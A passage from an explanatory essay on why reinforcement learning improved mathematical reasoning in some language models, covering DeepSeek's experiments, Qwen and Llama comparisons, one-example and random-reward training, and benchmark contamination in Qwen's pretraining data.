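R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. Its accuracy on the easiest three levels of MATH quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the whole run. Its mathematics training questions, which ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, were also harder than DeepSeekMath's. The two runs differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their results how much the larger model contributed.

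### DeepSeek's smaller models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It reports in the *Nature* supplement that neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning to become more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it recommends that researchers use large models to test reinforcement learning without SFT.

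A result in the same supplement seems to contradict this. DeepSeek trained the 7B base model of Qwen2-Math for about 10,000 steps and compared it with the finished Qwen2-Math model, which the Qwen team had trained using SFT and GRPO with a reward model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Qwen2-Math 7B | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek's version, trained from the base model | 22.3 | 18.1 |

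DeepSeek's version solved on average about four more problems out of 30 in each year. Both versions come from the same pretrained model, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the difference. The AIME 2025 problems came out after Qwen2-Math's release, so the model cannot have seen them in pretraining. This is some of the best evidence that the training methods of 2024 left a 7B model weaker than it could have been. But DeepSeek does not give the base model's own score or the length of the trained model's responses, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning added or whether longer reasoning was responsible.

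DeepSeek does not say which 7B model failed or how long it trained the model. The outcomes may have differed because Qwen2-Math had extensive mathematical pretraining. A general model of the same size would have produced far fewer correct solutions to learn from.

Larger models still did better. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning from a base model and after SFT on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

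| Size | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Not reported | 28.9 |
| 7B | 22.3 | 55.5 |
| 32B | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| 671B | 77.9 | Not applicable |

The 7B results come from different base models, Qwen2-Math for reinforcement learning and Qwen2.5-Math for imitation. Even so, the right-hand column shows that small models can make good use of long solutions. After imitating R1, a 1.5B model solved 28.9 percent of the problems, while the finished 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math solved only 3 of 30 (10 percent). An 8B Llama model trained the same way reached 50.4 percent. Small models therefore seem to have more trouble discovering long reasoning through trial and error than carrying it out.

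### PPO and GRPO on a 16B model

PPO's settings could also limit a small model's results. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16B model that uses 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a parameter in PPO's advantage formula, was set to the common default of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1.

ReFT also set λ to 0.95. At that value, a mistake 100 tokens before the end directly receives less than 1 percent of the error in the value model's final prediction, so PPO has to rely on the value model, which Kazemnejad and colleagues had found unreliable. With λ at 1, every token receives that final error in full, so a higher λ might have improved ReFT's results.

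DeepSeek also suspects that PPO's usual KL penalty discourages long responses, because the penalties on each token add up. But they add up only when a response keeps departing from what the reference model would write.

### Four behaviours in Qwen and Llama

If size were decisive, models of equal size should benefit about equally from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by training Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

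Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four responses per question, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30. Havrilla and colleagues had also used PPO with four responses per question, but Qwen's results show that sampling so few responses does not by itself prevent longer reasoning.

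To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviours in the responses:

- **Verification:** checking a result, for example by noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into intermediate targets.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and working out what would lead to it.

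Even before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours far more often than Llama, and it verified and backtracked more as it improved. Llama did little of either throughout. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed more of the four behaviours than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked, so a larger model from the same family would not necessarily have closed the gap.

Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama a small amount of SFT, which they call priming, before the same reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the priming examples. As controls, the researchers used examples with no reasoning and examples padded with meaningless tokens to the same length as the real ones.

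| Priming examples | Llama's accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| No reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Meaningless tokens | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | Similar to or above Qwen's |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |

The controls suggest that room for longer responses helps a model little if it doesn't know how to use it. The last row suggests that Llama mainly learned how to search from the priming examples, since it could not have copied correct answers from them. After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common and the other two less common.

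Priming is a kind of warm start, so this experiment supports Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that the content of a warm start matters more than whether there is one. Qwen performed worse after priming with empty reasoning, because it stopped exploring these behaviours. ReFT and Havrilla and colleagues used direct solutions for SFT, which may have had a similar effect.

But Countdown probably exaggerates the value of backtracking. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge, and trying combinations until one works is a natural way to play it. A model solving a GSM8K problem more often needs to set up the right calculation the first time.

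### Further pretraining of Llama

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach these behaviours more generally. They used Qwen2.5-32B to search for them in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that verification and backtracking were rare. They built one dataset from documents that contained the behaviours and another from documents that mostly lacked them, then used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both in the same format of question, reasoning and answer.

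Each dataset had only 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning on Countdown after further pretraining on the first dataset, but improved little after pretraining on the second. The same model had rewritten both datasets, so the difference cannot come merely from imitating Qwen's style.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to ordinary mathematics in a much larger experiment. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH questions. Qwen improved on all the benchmarks they tracked, and its correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama barely improved. It usually began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, much like the small models that had failed at DeepSeek.

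They then further pretrained Llama in different ways, each time with 20 billion tokens. The quality of the text made a large difference. After training on FineMath-4plus, Llama improved only slightly under reinforcement learning and still repeated itself. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more carefully refined collection of mathematical web pages, led to much larger gains.

Adding questions with short worked solutions to the web text brought no further gain until the mix also included some general instructions. Adding long solutions brought a large gain but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in response length. Raising the response limit gradually, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens, largely solved this problem. A low limit can therefore be useful early in training if it is raised later, but it was not raised in the 2024 runs with known limits.

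For the final models, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on another 20 billion in separate versions with short solutions, long solutions or both. These are the 3B model's scores with worked examples in the prompt, before reinforcement learning:

| Version | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 24.9 |
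| With short solutions | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| With long solutions | 56.1 | 30.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the version with short solutions did better than the version with long solutions. Afterward, the version with long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the version with short solutions did slightly worse, especially on hard benchmarks. A base model's accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. In another test, Llama had similar accuracy after 70 and 100 billion tokens of further pretraining, but reinforcement learning worked better after 100 billion.

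These results make it hard to argue that DeepSeekMath's base model was too weak at mathematics. It solved 36.2 percent of MATH, more than any of the 3B Llama versions in the table, but its pretraining text may have contained too few examples of checking and backtracking. The argument is more plausible for the original Llama 2 and CodeLLAMA, which had no comparable mathematical training. If they resembled the later Llama models, higher length limits or a weaker KL penalty might have produced mostly repetition.

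The match with Qwen does not show that ordinary web text is enough. Reasoning text, including solutions from DeepSeek's models, made up 30 percent of the last 20 billion training tokens for the version with long solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama had cleaned up much of the web text. The researchers list training without such solutions as future work.

### Improvement from a single question

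Experiments on Qwen models provide much of the evidence that better training could have achieved more in 2024, but these models improve with surprisingly little instruction. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B base model with GRPO, using a single question in each run. The average in the table covers six mathematics benchmarks.

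| Training questions | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

In one of the questions studied, wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. In most attempts, the base model already did every step except the last correctly. It gave 12.7 in 58 percent of all attempts and 12.8 in 6 percent.

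The model therefore had little mathematics to learn from this question, and training even rewarded a slightly wrong answer. The model soon gave the expected answer almost every time, yet its accuracy on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand training steps. Eventually its reasoning on the training question turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its responses to test questions remained readable.

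Wang, Yang and colleagues found that training on nearly any single question raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 30 points or more, unless the question was so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. Training that encouraged more varied output without rewarding correctness raised accuracy by 27.4 points. They attribute much of the improvement, including much of the gain from training on the full set, to the model learning to format its answers correctly.

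Scores from the Qwen team support the same conclusion. With four worked examples in its prompt, this base model solved 49.8 percent of MATH without further training, so a better prompt could have produced at least a third of the gain from training on one question. But that training raised the score to 73.6 percent, far above 49.8 and almost equal to the 75.8 percent of the finished 1.5B model. Training on one question thus seems to have brought out abilities from pretraining that a few examples in the prompt did not.

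The researchers report that training on one question also substantially improved an instruction-tuned 3B Llama model, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe the gains on Llama as minimal.

### Improvement from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math can improve even when the reward does not depend on the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises an experiment in which random rewards raised the 7B base model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

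A random reward should have no effect on average, because it raises the probability of a good response as often as that of a bad one. One proposed explanation for an effect is that GRPO's clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Suppose clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit, but training stops pushing it down at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited in both directions. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in program code, which may help it solve problems. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so clipping could not have had this effect there.

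Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the bias from clipping too small to carry a useful signal, and found that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family if they are strong enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more weight on the starting model and the prompt. It describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests this is because a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that some random updates then happen to reinforce.

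### Test problems in Qwen's pretraining data

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving several models the first 60 percent of each problem and checking whether they could complete it word for word. The table shows their success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
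|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For example, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it. The models did much worse on problems published after their release, which is strong evidence that the older problems were in the pretraining data.

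Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 problems. This does not prove that it had memorised the solutions, because a model that can fill in the rest of the question can then solve it in the normal way.

To test the effect of rewards without the help of memorised material, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, beyond the limit the researchers had estimated for the base model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 come from memorised material and not from strong mathematical ability.

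That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Besides being new, long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH problems in mostly requiring exact calculation, where a change of style or format may not help. Wu and colleagues also found, as Liu and colleagues had, that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only made up for an unsuitable prompt format, which a model can do without having memorised anything.

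*Exploration vs Exploitation* defends its results by arguing that its training questions do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned about the test questions, which a model may already have memorised, whatever it is later trained on.

Either way, scores on older benchmarks probably overstate what reinforcement learning taught the Qwen models of 2025. They also make the 2024 runs look worse by comparison, because those runs usually started from models that had already learned how to present an answer through SFT. Wu and colleagues applied the same training to the finished Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which had also been through SFT, and it gained very little.

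But at least some of the later progress must be real. DeepSeek's version of Qwen2-Math scored 13.5 points higher than the finished model on AIME 2025. On a 2024 Chinese olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent, while the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2 percent. DeepSeek says the olympiad took place after V3-Base's training data ended. It also removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but concedes that paraphrases may have remained.

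### Had later base models already read long reasoning?

Another possibility is that base models of late 2024 had learned to write long chains of thought from web text, some of it written by other models. OpenAI released o1, which DeepSeek calls the first reasoning model, in September 2024. If text like o1's had reached the pretraining data, reinforcement learning would only have had to elicit reasoning that the models had already learned.

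The most direct evidence is DeepSeek's account of V3-Base in the *Nature* supplement. DeepSeek says the model's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also says V3-Base had seen a lot of reasoning in mathematical and programming texts, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

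In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, stresses that the method depends heavily on a base model that can already solve some problems. V3-Base averages 15.6 percent on AIME. A model that solves a problem at that rate gets at least one correct answer to learn from in 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1 percent, only 15 percent of groups include a correct answer.

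None of this shows that V3-Base was trained on long chains of thought. DeepSeek gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. Answers from earlier OpenAI models would mostly have been direct solutions. On a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens and rarely included reflection or backtracking, while DeepSeek-R1 used 8,793 tokens of reasoning.

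DeepSeek trained its version of Qwen2-Math partly to rule out this explanation. The base model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's output, yet after training it performed well above the finished Qwen2-Math. It could still have learned from people thinking aloud in online forums, or from the synthetic problems in its pretraining data. Qwen2.5 came out in the same month as o1, and there is no comparable account of how much reasoning text its data contained.

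The hypothesis remains plausible because small amounts of such text can have a large effect. Gandhi and colleagues changed how Llama responded to reinforcement learning by first training it on only 8.3 million tokens. However, they concentrated these tokens at the end of pretraining, where the text probably had more influence than it would have had scattered through trillions of tokens.

The models of early 2024 could not have been trained on o1's output, and Llama 2 and Galactica are unlikely to have been trained on much text from any recent chat model. A lack of long reasoning text may help explain why second thoughts such as "wait" stayed rare in DeepSeekMath's responses even when Zeng and colleagues retrained its base model in 2025. But the retrained model learned to write responses four times as long and to check its results more often, so it did not need text from a reasoning model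 to start developing longer, more careful reasoning.
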